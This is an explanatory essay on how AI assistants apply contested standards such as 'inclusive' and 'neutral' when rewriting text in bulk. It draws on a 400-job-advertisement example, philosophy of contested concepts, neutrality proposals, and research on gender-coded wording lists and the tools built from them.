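# How AI assistants should apply contested standards when rewriting text at scale

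## What it means to rewrite text toward a value-laden standard

Companies, universities and government offices now ask AI assistants (language models that a business or developer has deployed to carry out people's instructions) to edit existing documents. Much of this editing has a plain aim, such as shortening a text or correcting its spelling. Other edits are meant to make a text more inclusive, neutral or respectful. These are contested standards, meaning that informed people may all value them and still disagree about what they require of a given sentence. To rewrite toward such a standard, an assistant has to decide which words fall short of it, and the person who requested the edit often hasn't said.

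### One instruction and 400 advertisements

Suppose an employer asks an assistant to make 400 job advertisements "more inclusive". One of them contains the sentence "You are a competitive, decisive engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers."

"Competitive" is a matter of tone. It describes a temperament, and removing it would not change the job. An editor who thinks the word puts some applicants off can cut it and lose little factual information. "Decisive" is less clearly a matter of tone, because it is close to a requirement for an engineer who must shut down a failing system at three in the morning without asking anyone.

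"Lead" may describe a real duty. If the engineer will supervise five people, "work with a young team" misleads applicants about the job, and perhaps about its grade and pay. If nobody will report to the engineer, "lead" was flattery and can be cut. An editor can't tell which is true from the sentence alone, but might be able to from the rest of the advertisement, and the manager who wrote it will certainly know.

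"Young" is about age, not gender. An employer who gave the instruction with women applicants in mind may not have considered age, though a 55-year-old applicant probably would. "Young team" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the members are in their twenties or that the team formed recently. Changing it to "new team" would fix the phrase only if the team formed recently, and would otherwise make it false.

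An assistant asked to make the job ad inclusive could return "You are a motivated engineer who will lead a new team and support our customers." It could also return "You are an engineer who will join a friendly team and help our customers succeed." The first version makes fewer changes and keeps the duty to lead a team, but it assumes that "young" meant "new". The second drops that duty and adds a claim the original didn't make, that the team is friendly. The employer could not fairly say that the assistant had disobeyed in either case, because "inclusive" might mean removing discouraging words, explicitly welcoming certain groups, or something else.

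### Who has a stake in the edit

The employer is the instructing party, the person or institution that orders the rewriting. It wants applicants, perhaps different ones from those it has been getting, and it is publicly and legally responsible for the advertisements. It also bears the consequences if 400 advertisements describe its jobs somewhat inaccurately.

Whoever requests the rewrite may not have written any of the text. A batch of 400 job advertisements may come from forty hiring managers, who know which duties are real and will interview the applicants, but who may not have been told about the rewriting. The readers, in this case job seekers, see only the final version and act on it. Someone who decides against applying leaves no record, so a bad edit is hard to notice afterwards.

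The developer, the company that trained the model, is the least visible party. That training shaped the model's defaults, meaning the wording, tone or reading of a standard that the model uses when its instructions don't settle the matter. The developer sells the same model to employers who disagree about inclusion, and any of them may blame the developer for an edit they dislike.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, gives some guidance on how these parties rank. It uses "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, namely Anthropic, the businesses that deploy the model, and its users. Claude should consider everyone else's interests but is not bound by their instructions. It should treat a document supplied by a user, including any instructions inside it, as information.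 If a hiring manager had typed "do not change this paragraph" at the top of an advertisement, Claude should consider the note when working out what the employer wants, but would not have to obey it. This is a sensible defence against stray or malicious commands in documents, but it is awkward in the advertisement case because the people who know whether "lead" is a duty have no authority over the edit.

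OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models that can "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent. A model told to make job advertisements "more inclusive" has to use that judgment on nearly every word. Much of its interpretation of "inclusive" will then come from its developer's training, whether or not the developer ever thought about job advertisements.

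### How the task differs from its neighbours

Correcting grammar is the task most similar to rewriting toward a value-laden standard. If an advertisement contains "our engineers works in Leeds", almost every competent reader will agree on the error and the repair, and anyone can check the result against a rule. There is no comparable rule for checking a change to the word "competitive". The two kinds of edit sometimes overlap, as with the singular "they", which some people treat as a question of grammar and others as a question of inclusion, but most grammatical edits don't raise this ambiguity.

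Requests about style usually also imply a limit on what to change. Askell and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay. That user probably doesn't want radical changes, so an assistant that altered the content would be reading the request too liberally. This limit is less helpful when an employer asks for "inclusive" text, because the employer may want some content changes, such as dropping a degree requirement that the job does not need, and may strongly object to others.

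Writing a new advertisement from a list of duties is also different from rewriting one. It involves value-laden choices too, but there is no earlier author whose meaning the assistant could lose. A rewrite has to move the text toward the standard while preserving everything the standard doesn't touch, and these two aims can conflict within a single word, as they do with "lead".

If someone asks an assistant whether words like "competitive" discourage women from applying, the assistant can lay out the evidence, report the disagreement and keep its own opinion to itself. Anthropic's document sets this sort of professional reticence as the default for hot-button political topics. An edit leaves much less room for reticence, because the assistant has to either keep "competitive" in the advertisement or remove it, and both are decisions. It could offer the employer alternatives for one sentence,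 but it cannot sensibly do that for every doubtful word in 400 documents. Applicants who read the published version also see no sign that anyone made a choice.

### How often people ask for rewriting

Requests to alter existing text make up a large part of what people do with assistants. In the commonly cited 2025 study of ChatGPT use by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, two-thirds of the writing messages asked for changes to text the user had supplied, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That figure covers translation and the generation of arguments and summaries, as well as editing and critique.

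Newer workplace data isolate editing better. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts typed into Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter of all use was editing text. The wider category of "content refinement" accounted for 34% of prompts from people in government and public administration, and for 31% from people in human resources and administration, the sort of office that would handle the 400 advertisements. In a separate sample from 2025, the category grew from under 22% of prompts in June to 28.5% in September. These counts cover only the chat product, not the assistant's use inside programs such as Word, so they may well miss a good deal of editing.

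The share is different in general use, where *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) puts editing or critique of supplied text at 8.07% of Australian conversations in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. The gap is unsurprising because the WildChat conversations include a lot of fiction and private use, and the two studies categorize requests differently.

People mostly want more than correction from such editing. In a story-writing experiment, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that 38% of participants' requests were to condense, restructure or partly edit their text, while 3% were to check spelling or grammar. That is one narrow setting, and editing requests were rare in the paper's other study, where the task left little room for rephrasing. None of these sources counts how many requests name a contested standard. We can also learn little from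 studies of chat logs about jobs that an employer's software sends to a model in bulk, so we don't know how common the 400-advertisement case is.

### How a language model produces a rewrite

A human editor who replaces "young" with "new" in the advertisement only has to work on that word. The rest of the text stays the same unless the editor changes it.

A language model ordinarily edits an advertisement by generating the whole text again, including the words that stay the same. It receives the instruction and the advertisement together as one input and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the new version is complete. Models are good at copying because a word's presence in the input strongly raises its probability at the matching place in the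 output, but the copying has to succeed at every step.

Even a small chance of changing each word unnecessarily adds up over a document. Suppose an advertisement has 300 words, none of which need changing, and the model reproduces each one with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. The chance that it reproduces all 300 is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. Across 400 such advertisements, it would make 120 unnecessary changes on average. At a probability of 0.99 per word, only about one advertisement in twenty would be unchanged. These numbers are invented, and real probabilities vary widely between words. They are close to 1 for the company's name and much lower for an adjective that the instruction might seem to cover.

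Training affects the direction in which a model departs from the original text. After learning to predict ordinary text, a model goes through further training in which people or other models score its answers, and wording that resembles high-scoring answers becomes more probable. A request to make an advertisement "more inclusive" also implies that something is wrong with it, so returning it unchanged would look like a failure to respond. Each word choice also affects the ones after it. Once the model has replaced "competitive" with "collaborative", the words most likely to follow are those that usually appear near "collaborative", so it may also change "lead" to "join" even though no one objected to "lead".

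The effect is well documented. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that three commercial models changed the meaning of student essays more than the students' own revisions did, with sizeable shifts even when the models were told to make minimal edits or fix only the grammar. The study measured these changes but did not test their cause, so the part of the explanation that rests on training is an inference. Developers can also avoid regenerating the text by having the model output only a list of replacements, such as "new" for "young" in line four, and letting ordinary software apply them. Many coding assistants work this way. Everything not on the list stays unchanged, though the model still has to judge what belongs on it.

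### What scale adds

If the forty hiring managers had each revised their own ten advertisements, they would have applied forty ideas of what "inclusive" means. Only some would have cut "competitive". Hardly any would have cut "lead" from an advertisement for a supervisory job, since they know which jobs are supervisory. Their mistakes would have differed, and each manager's mistakes would have affected at most ten advertisements.

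An assistant applies the same defaults to all 400 advertisements. If it tends to treat "lead" as a matter of tone, it will tend to do so wherever the word appears, and supervisory posts across the company will sound like junior ones. When software sends each advertisement to the model separately, chance in the choice of tokens can also produce "motivated" in one and "driven" in the next, so the employer gets some inconsistency as well as a shared slant. Askell and colleagues make a related point about Claude's answers in general, saying that its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices" because many people send it similar messages. In a bulk job, a single request is enough to make a choice of wording a policy, and other employers who give the same model the same vague instruction will get much the same policy.

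People also check less of the output in a bulk job. A person who asks for help with one paragraph will normally read what comes back. But if the assistant makes a dozen changes to each of 400 advertisements, a reviewer who spends fifteen seconds on each change would need twenty hours to check all 4,800, and the employer was presumably trying to save that time. Some businesses run models in automated pipelines with no person in the exchange, which Anthropic's document expressly allows for. Even a human resources reviewer who compares the old and new sentences may be unable to tell whether "lead" was a duty without asking the manager who wrote the advertisement.

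## What makes a standard contested

A standard is contested for a given text if informed people who all accept the standard interpret it in ways that call for different changes to that text, and would still do so after agreeing on the facts. Someone who thinks inclusion is pointless doesn't make "inclusive" contested, because that person rejects the standard. Two editors who disagree about the word "lead" only because one of them knows that the engineer will supervise five people don't make it contested either, because they disagree only about the facts. A standard can be contested for one text and not for another, since people who disagree about how to make a job advertisement inclusive may agree about a bus timetable. A conception of a contested standard is one interpretation of it that is precise enough to decide which words to change.

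### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) began by comparing two arguments about a picture. If people disagree about whether it is painted in oil or tempera, they still know what would make either claim true. People arguing about whether it is a work of art may disagree about what that term should cover. Gallie held that some disputes of the second kind never end but are still rational, because each side has respectable arguments that cannot win over everyone.

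In "Essentially Contested Concepts", W. B. Gallie showed how a standard can become contested by inventing a sport, something like skittles, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. The sport has no points or judges. One team's supporters prize speed and another's prize direction. Every throw needs some of both, and neither group can prove that its ranking is correct.

Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. It must express approval of some achievement, the achievement must have several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as the achievement must also be open to unpredictable change. Each party must know that others use the concept differently, and must defend its own use against theirs. The last two conditions distinguish a contested concept from a confusion. All parties must trace their use to an example whose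 authority they all accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves what that example achieved. One of Gallie's cases was democracy, which people may take to mean primarily a majority's power to choose and remove governments, every citizen's equal chance of office, or constant participation in political life. They can all appeal to the same history of revolts and reforms.

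"Inclusive" meets the first five conditions fairly easily. It praises a combination of tone, job requirements and the choice of whom to address, which editors weigh differently and reconsider as usage changes. A shared example is harder to find. The campaigns that ended separate newspaper columns for men's and women's jobs might serve, but an employer thinking of disabled applicants would probably look to a different history. It also isn't obvious that competition over the word improves job advertisements. Gallie had a similar worry that competition over "democracy" might only feed conflict.

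If the shared example is missing, two employers who ask for inclusive text may mean different things, and neither has to think the other is wrong. This matters more to a philosopher than to an assistant with 400 advertisements to edit, because the word "inclusive" alone doesn't determine the changes, whether the employers disagree about one standard or have two different ones in mind.

### One concept, several conceptions

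In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) explained how people can share a concept and still disagree about much of what it requires. They can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, because "arbitrary" and "proper" leave each person free to supply their own principles. Rawls called these sets of principles conceptions of justice. He took the distinction between concept and conception from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and said that it settles no important questions.

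A comparable formula for job advertisements might be that an inclusive advertisement doesn't put off suitable applicants without good reason. An employer who wants to delete "competitive" and one who wants to keep it could both accept this formula but disagree about who is suitable and which reasons are good.

In a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished appealing to a concept from laying down a conception. A parent who tells children not to treat others unfairly has some examples in mind, but expects the children to apply the instruction to situations the parent never considered, and will give up an example if a child shows that it was wrong. This parent has appealed to the concept of fairness. A parent who listed rulings on controversial cases, or told the children to follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, would have laid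 down a conception, and the parent's own view would then decide the matter. Dworkin argued that constitutional clauses such as the ban on "cruel and unusual punishment" look vague only to readers who take them for failed attempts to lay down a conception, and that more detail would not make them more precise.

An employer who asks an assistant to "make these more inclusive" may want it to work out what inclusion requires, and would listen to an argument for keeping the word "decisive". Or the employer may be thinking of last month's memo from the legal department and have forgotten to attach it, in which case the assistant needs to ask for the memo.

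An appeal to a concept still constrains the interpreter. Dworkin wrote that a court that finds the death penalty cruel must rely on a principle that connects that punishment with the thumbscrew and the rack. An assistant could reason in the same way from a clear case, such as an advertisement for "a salesman under 30", to the harder case of "competitive". But judges have public authority to do this, while an assistant has only the authority the employer gave it.

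### Words that describe and evaluate

Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) examines the further difficulty that many ethical words describe and evaluate at once. His examples include "coward", "brutality" and "gratitude". Whether an act was brutal depends on what happened, so people can apply the word rightly or wrongly. If the act was brutal, that usually gives someone a reason to act. Philosophers call such concepts thick, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "ought".

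R. M. Hare, another British philosopher, thought that one could split a thick concept into a neutral description and a prescription. Calling an act "brutal" would then mean that it has certain features and that one ought not to do acts with those features. Williams replied that there may be no neutral description that picks out the same acts. To apply the concept to new cases, people have to understand what its users care about, even if they don't share the concern.

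A list of forbidden words is an attempt at the kind of neutral description Hare thought possible. Software can find the words without information about why someone objected to them. The list is a measurable proxy for the standard, and if Williams was right, it will go wrong on new cases. "Young" may put off older applicants when it describes the team, but an advertisement for a youth worker can hardly avoid the word.

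Some words in the advertisement are also thick. "Decisive", for example, is both praise and close to a job requirement. Williams accepted that an outsider can learn to anticipate how a community uses a concept without adopting its values. A language model might be able to do the same, if it can learn the point of a word as well as its past uses.

### Four disputes about one edit

A recruiter who complains that an edit "isn't inclusive" can mean several things. Suppose two recruiters disagree about cutting "competitive" from a job advertisement. They may disagree about what "inclusive" means, because one thinks it concerns tone and the other thinks it concerns requirements. They may agree that an inclusive advertisement states no unneeded requirements, but disagree about whether "competitive" is unneeded for an engineer who has to win contracts. One of them may doubt that inclusiveness is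 worth pursuing here if it makes the description less vivid. Or they may agree on all of this and want more women to apply, but disagree about whether cutting the word will achieve that.

Only the disagreement about whether the edit works is mainly empirical, since the employer could publish both versions and count the applicants. Facts about the job also help determine how the standard applies, but someone still has to judge how much competitiveness amounts to a real need.

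Counting applicants cannot establish what "inclusive" means. Suppose cutting "competitive" from a job ad attracted no more women. A recruiter who cut the word to attract women would have to reconsider, but one who cut it because it was an unnecessary requirement could still leave it out. Gallie made a similar distinction when discussing democracy. He set aside whether an actual practice is democratic and which arrangements will produce democratic results, and examined the aspirations people express with the word.

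### Vague standards and style guides

"Concise" is also a term of praise, but people mostly disagree about it by degrees. One editor might cut a 300-word advertisement to 220 words and another to 180, and each would probably accept the other's version. An employer who cares about the difference can settle it with a word limit. Editors with different conceptions of "inclusive" can make opposite changes, one adding a sentence where the other deletes a word, and a number won't settle which of them is right. A standard can be both vague and contested. Gallie thought that essentially contested concepts were always vague, because one proper use of such a concept doesn't reliably show what the next should be.

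A style guide can give editors a rule to follow even when people disagree about the standard behind it. If a university's guide prescribes "chair" instead of "chairman", staff can still dispute that choice, but an assistant told to follow the guide can apply it and anyone can check the result. The university has chosen one conception of gender-neutral language. Its guide still won't cover every case, and may not include a rule for words like "competitive".

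### Four readings of "inclusive"

Suppose the hiring manager has supplied the facts behind the engineer's sentence, "You are a competitive, decisive engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers." The engineer will supervise five people and must sometimes shut down a failing system without asking anyone. The team formed last year. The job doesn't require competitiveness, and the company has few women engineers and few engineers over 50.

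Under some conceptions of "inclusive", whether a text qualifies depends on its use of gender-coded words. These words don't refer to men or women, but researchers have listed them as associated with stereotypes of one or the other. The lists generally class "competitive", "decisive" and "lead" as masculine and "support" as feminine, and none of them includes "young".

| Conception of "inclusive" | Rewritten sentence |
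|---|---|
| No gender-coded words | You are a driven, quick-thinking engineer who will manage a young team and help our customers. |
| Equal numbers of masculine and feminine words | You are a decisive, cooperative engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers. |
| No requirement beyond what the job needs | You are a decisive engineer who will lead a new team and support our customers. |
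| Explicit encouragement to under-represented groups | You are a competitive, decisive engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers. We particularly welcome applications from women and from people over 50. |

The version without coded words keeps "young", which may deter more people than anything it removed. It replaces "competitive" with "driven", which has much the same tone. It also weakens "decisive", since a quick-thinking engineer might still wait for permission.

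Substituting "cooperative", which the lists class as feminine, for one word balances the count. The sentence now has two masculine and two feminine words, but it also has a requirement that nobody asked for. An editor would normally count across the whole advertisement, so whether this sentence needed changing would depend on all the others.

An editor concerned with unneeded requirements keeps "decisive" and "lead", because both are true of the job. Of the four conceptions, only this one gives an editor a reason to change "young". A ban on coded words would remove "decisive" and "lead". The sentence is also out of balance, because "support" is its only feminine word.

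Explicit encouragement leaves the original sentence unchanged, so an invitation to people over 50 oddly comes right after "young team". Some people would also say that naming particular groups is the opposite of inclusive, because an employer should address every applicant alike.

An editor who has enough facts can write job-ad text that passes all four tests: "You are an engineer who will manage a new team, help our customers and shut down failing systems without waiting for permission. We particularly welcome applications from women and from people over 50." It contains no coded words, so the counts of masculine and feminine words are equal, at zero.

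The disagreement remains, however, because on each conception some of these changes are collateral edits, meaning changes the standard did not call for. Someone concerned only with requirements had no reason to replace "lead" or "support", and may dislike the added invitation. The version also relies on facts that the original sentence didn't contain, and an assistant rewriting 400 advertisements would often lack them.

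### Three accounts of "neutral"

People disagree about what counts as "neutral" in much the same way. Suppose a town council wants neutral wording for its consultation page, and a residents' group has sent in this sentence: "The council's reckless plan to ban cars from the High Street will destroy local shops." The council is giving the instructions and is also one side of the argument.

Wikipedia's neutral point of view (NPOV) policy requires articles to represent, fairly and in proportion, the significant views that reliable sources have published. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) divides the policy into tone and due weight. An editor should not state opinions as facts, or facts as opinions, and should give each view space according to its prominence in the sources. The result need not fall midway between the sides. A neutral account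 of the High Street plan might read: "The council plans to ban cars from the High Street. The traders' association expects shops to lose business, while a study for the council forecasts more customers on foot."

This approach is attractive because editors who disagree about the plan can still agree about what the sources contain. The policy exists in 126 of Wikipedia's language editions, and volunteers apply it to subjects far more bitterly disputed than traffic. The approach works less well for a single sentence in a bulk job. The rewrite above needs two sources that the residents never mentioned. Without them, an assistant can correct the tone by cutting "reckless", but it has no basis for deciding how much weight to give each view. Johnson and colleagues say that even on Wikipedia, due weight is often the much harder part to assess.

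In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, proposed that an AI system asked about a controversial topic should by default give the answer with "maximum equal approval", meaning the highest approval rate that all sides can reach together. Researchers would measure this by showing a candidate answer to people on each side and asking whether it fairly includes their view among others. If 80% of the plan's opponents and 20% of its supporters approve of one High Street text, and 55% of each side approve of another, the second text ranks higher. It would also rank above a bland text that 30% of each side approved.

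This makes neutrality measurable without requiring anyone to judge the plan. It rests on equal respect for the people who hold the views, without claiming that the views are equally good. It also doesn't aim to leave everyone's opinion unchanged. Stray rejects that aim because a system trained to achieve it would have to hide good arguments.

If the definition requires strictly equal approval, it can favour a text that both sides approve of less. Suppose that 70% of opponents and 60% of supporters approve of one text, while 50% of each group approve of another. Strict equality would favour the second. Choosing the text whose lowest approval rate is highest would avoid that result, and part of Stray's wording fits this reading better.

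Stray presents the proposal as a formal version of Wikipedia's policy, but the two can conflict. If nine in ten published studies found that car-free streets gain trade, Wikipedia's editors would give the traders' fears less room. Under equal approval, opponents of the plan must find their view in the text as often as supporters find theirs, whatever the evidence shows. Someone also has to define the sides. A disabled resident who supports cleaner streets but can't reach the shops without a car fits neither group well. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups.

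*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that full neutrality cannot be achieved, because moderate views are also a political position and taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger. An editor of the High Street sentence faces this problem when choosing the verb. Opponents say the council will "ban cars", supporters say it will "pedestrianise" the street, and the editor has to use some term for the plan.

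Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues hold that neutrality can still come in degrees, and they describe eight ways to approximate it, each with drawbacks. Some apply to a whole system, such as giving all users much the same answer, but four apply to a single response and can be tried on the residents' sentence. An assistant that refused to edit the sentence would leave "reckless" in place, which suits the residents. One that avoided the issue might write "The council has published a plan for the High Street", which offends nobody but omits the dispute. Presenting every reasonable view would produce something like the Wikipedia version, but longer. The assistant could also keep the sentence and label it as the opinion of a group that opposes the plan, which is particularly useful in editing because it preserves the residents' own words.

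The argument is strongest as a warning against searching for the one neutral wording. It is less convincing against a policy like Wikipedia's of reporting positions rather than seeking a middle ground between them. And an editor who says that one text is closer to neutral than another needs some account of neutrality, so the editor still has to choose among conceptions of it.

### Whether everything is contested

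A standard must be more than open to dispute to count as contested. Gallie grants at the start of his paper that any use of any concept can be challenged. Somebody will object to the singular "they", or to calling a person without a licence an engineer. If such objections were enough, every standard would be contested, and an assistant that took the label seriously could not finish even an advertisement. Karklina (2022), writing about human dignity in law, notes that scholars have taken Gallie's idea far beyond his original proposal, and that calling a vague concept essentially contested is tempting because it relieves the pressure to define it. An assistant could pick up the same habit and respond to every instruction by asking a question.

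For editing, it is enough to ask whether informed people affected by the text would want different edits. This test can be applied without deciding whether "inclusive" is one concept or several. Nobody wants "our engineers works in Leeds" to stay as it is. Two readers of a shortened advertisement might have preferred different lengths, but both would accept the result. Once the manager confirms that the team formed last year, changing "young" to "new" should satisfy nearly everyone who cared about the word. But a manager who wants to give fair warning of a hard-driving office and an applicant who would have been put off by the word "competitive" could know all the same facts and still want different edits.

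Deciding who is informed and who is affected takes judgment, much as choosing the sides does in Stray's proposal. An assistant can seldom survey people, so it has to predict what they would want, and it will sometimes be wrong. But the test can be applied to each change separately, which helps with a large job. No one affected would object to many of the edits in 400 advertisements, and the assistant can make those while the employer decides what to do about "competitive".

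## Lists of gendered words and the experiments behind them

An employer who can't decide what to do about "competitive" in 400 advertisements could let software count words instead. Many tools for checking job advertisements count the masculine and feminine gender-coded words in the text and report which kind is more common. This count is a proxy for the standard. It takes little effort, and two people who run it on the same advertisement will get the same answer, whereas they might disagree about whether the advertisement is inclusive. But the count helps only if it rises and falls with whatever the employer cares about.

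*Evidence That Gendered Wording in Job Advertisements Exists and Sustains Gender Inequality* (Gaucher, Friesen and Kay, 2011) contains the best-known lists, with 42 masculine entries and 40 feminine ones. Many entries are stems followed by an asterisk, which stands for any ending, so "compet*" matches "compete", "competitive" and "competence". An advertisement's masculine score is the proportion of its words that match the masculine list, and its feminine score is calculated the same way.

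The engineer's sentence, "You are a competitive, decisive engineer who will lead a young team and support our customers", has 16 words. "Competitive" matches "compet*", "lead" matches "lead*", and "decisive" has its own entry, so the masculine score is 3/16, or 18.75%. "Support" matches "support*", so the feminine score is 1/16, or 6.25%. No other word in the sentence matches either list. The percentages look high because the text is short. If these four words were the only matches in a 300-word advertisement, the masculine score would be 1%, which is ordinary, and the feminine score would be about 0.33%.

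### What 4,000 advertisements contained

In 1973 Bem and Bem found that women were more interested in male-dominated jobs when a newspaper page listed all jobs alphabetically than when it put those jobs under a heading for men. American employers gave up such headings around that time. In a 2011 paper, Gaucher and colleagues started from this research on explicit bias and asked whether subtler wording still indicated to readers who a job was for.

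The researchers took the words on their lists from psychological work on personality, stereotypes and relationships. Some came from published lists of "agentic" traits, such as ambition and independence, and "communal" traits, such as warmth and concern for others. Others came from studies of the traits people associate with men or women, the oldest from 1974. The lists therefore record stereotypes psychologists had already documented, rather than job seekers' reactions to each word in an advertisement.

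The first archival study used 493 advertisements from two Canadian job sites, covering six mostly male occupations, such as plumber and computer programmer, and five mostly female ones, such as nurse and bookkeeper. Masculine words made up 0.97% of the text for the male-dominated jobs and 0.70% for the female-dominated ones. This gap of 0.40 standard deviations is modest, amounting to less than one extra word in a 300-word advertisement. The gap was smaller, at 0.24 standard deviations, in a larger sample of 3,640 student placements at the University of Waterloo. Masculine words made up 1.12% of advertisements aimed at male-dominated faculties such as engineering and 0.91% of those aimed at faculties such as arts. Feminine words were about equally common on both sides in both samples.

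Gaucher and colleagues read this lopsided pattern as support for social dominance theory, which holds that institutions help dominant groups keep others out of their positions. They also considered social role theory, which holds that people describe a job in terms of whoever usually does it, so advertisements for nurses should contain more feminine words. The lack of a confirmed difference in feminine words is weak evidence for preferring one theory over the other. On the job sites, feminine words were slightly more common in the advertisements for female-dominated jobs (0.67% against 0.57%), and the sample may have been too small to confirm a gap of that size. *Language in job advertisements*, a later study in PNAS Nexus, allows that wording may affect who enters an occupation and that the workforce may also affect the wording.

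### How readers reacted

To test whether the words affect readers, the researchers wrote two versions each of six job advertisements, for an engineer, a plumber, a nurse, an administrative assistant, a real estate agent and a retail sales manager. For example, a hospital was "determined to deliver superior medical treatment" in the masculine version and "committed to providing top quality health care" in the feminine one. Each student read three masculine and three feminine advertisements.

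Forty-three students estimated what share of the workers in each job were women. Their estimates averaged 43% after masculine wording and 49% after feminine wording, and the difference was similar for male and female students. The job itself mattered far more, with estimates of about 20% for the engineering and plumbing jobs and 59% for the others.

In the next experiment, 63 women and 33 men rated the appeal of the same jobs on a scale from 1 to 7. Women gave the jobs with masculine wording an average of 4.16 and those with feminine wording 4.50. Men rated the masculine wording higher, with an average of 4.61 compared with 4.22 for the feminine. In a final experiment, 118 women each read one version of the real estate advertisement. They gave the masculine version an average of 3.86 and the feminine one 4.34, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

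In the experiment by Gaucher and colleagues, men preferred the masculine wording by 0.39 points and women preferred the feminine wording by 0.34, and the two effects were almost identical on the paper's own measure of effect size. Gaucher and colleagues concluded that wording mainly affects women, because the men's preference fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). But the experiment had half as many men as women, so it was less able to confirm an effect in men. In a doctoral thesis on the same research, *Institutional-level Contributors to Inequality*, Gaucher (2010) stated that men preferred the masculine wording. In a further sample, the 37 men showed no clear preference, while the 36 women again preferred the feminine versions. It remains uncertain whether an employer who switched to feminine wording would lose some men's interest.

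To find out why women preferred the feminine versions, the researchers also asked participants to rate statements such as "I could fit in well at this company". Women expected to belong more when the wording was feminine (4.09 against 3.71 for the real estate job), but they rated their ability to do that job about the same (4.99 and 4.89). In a statistical analysis, belonging explained part of the wording's effect on appeal, while skill did not clearly explain any of it. This is suggestive, but participants rated appeal and belonging in one sitting, so a woman who liked the job for some other reason might also have said that she would fit in.

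Some of the paired advertisements also described different work. In the feminine version of the engineering advertisement, the engineer would "provide general support to project teams", while in the masculine version the engineer would "direct project groups". The feminine administrative advertisement offered a good work/life balance, and the masculine one offered impressive salaries. In the real estate pair, one agent would connect the client with the seller and the other would negotiate. Gaucher and colleagues checked that readers thought the two versions required similar skill, but supporting a project is a different job from directing it, even if both take equal skill. Women may have been reacting partly to the duties, which an editor couldn't change without misdescribing the job.

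The test advertisements also used far more gendered words than real ones. Masculine words made up 8.4% of the masculine versions on average, against about 1% of real advertisements. Gaucher and colleagues answer that a few real advertisements reach 8%, and that job seekers read dozens of advertisements, so the effects of a few words in each may add up. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also compared masculine wording only with feminine wording, never with a version that had neither, so the experiments don't show whether deleting "competitive" would help if nothing feminine replaced it.

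### Start-ups and established firms

In *Does gendered wording in job advertisements deter women from joining start-ups?*, Seong and Parker (2023) repeated and extended the 2011 work, comparing start-ups with established firms. The original findings held for start-ups but not for established firms.

Seong and Parker propose, with some evidence, that the reason is "positive expectancy violation", a response to something that turns out better than expected. Presumably feminine wording pleasantly surprises a woman who expects a start-up to be unwelcoming, but does less to change what she already expects of an established firm.

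The result suggests that rewording may not help an employer with 400 advertisements, which is unlikely to be a start-up. It is also hard to reconcile with the original paper, whose test advertisements included a hospital and an engineering firm with many clients. These sound much more like established organisations, where the effect did not reappear, than new ventures. If the explanation is right, the effect may also come more from the appeal of feminine wording than from any harm done by masculine wording. Deleting "competitive" would then achieve little even at a start-up.

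### From a journal article to a web tool

Kat Matfield, then head of product at a London events firm, turned the lists into a free website called Gender Decoder. According to Chief Learning Officer's *Decoding Gender*, Matfield had read a blog post about checking advertisements by hand for coded words, thought a computer could do it better, and wrote the tool in a weekend. A user pastes in an advertisement, and the site rates it as leaning masculine or feminine and lists the words behind the rating.

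Some later accounts of the research state its findings more strongly than the evidence allows. Matfield writes on the front page of *Gender Decoder for Job Ads* that masculine-coded language "puts women off applying". The 2011 experiments measured students' interest, not applications, and MIT Sloan reports that a later study by Castilla and Rho found no effect of practical importance on behaviour during recruitment. A University of Oregon guide to the tool tells staff that feminine wording does not reduce men's interest, but the results for men are too uncertain to support that claim.

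The scoring changed as well. *Gender Decoder for tech job ads*, another programmer's version of Matfield's tool, rates an ad by the relative proportion of masculine and feminine words. The engineer's sentence scores three to one masculine, and a 600-word advertisement containing it would score the same if it had no other coded words.

The lists have grown since 2011. That version presents its entries as the ones the 2011 researchers used, but it adds "driven", "champion" and "fearless" to the masculine list, and "inclusive" and stems for "collaborate" and "enthusiastic" to the feminine list. An editor who replaces "competitive" with "driven" would remove a masculine word under the 2011 list but not under this version. An employer who adds "we are an inclusive company" would make the advertisement count as more feminine under this version.

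Researchers now also use such lists to measure gendered language. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (2020) used words based on the 2011 lists to calculate a gender score for British vacancies. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) counted agentic and communal words from German lists in résumés written by language models, and found no broad difference between men's and women's résumés. Word counts suit this kind of research reasonably well because many errors average out over thousands of texts, but they are riskier as a guide to editing, where each error can change an advertisement's meaning.

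### Where the count goes wrong

Some stems match words that have nothing to do with a stereotype. "Respon*" is on the feminine list and matches "Responsibilities", a standard heading in job advertisements. Gaucher and colleagues reported that their masculine test advertisements contained no feminine words, although the appendix prints each job's duties under that heading, so their count must have left it out. An ordinary tool might count it. "Child*" matches the job title "early childhood educator", one of the female-dominated occupations in their first study. "Commit*" matches "committee", and "lead*" matches "lead pipes", which might appear in an advertisement for a plumber.

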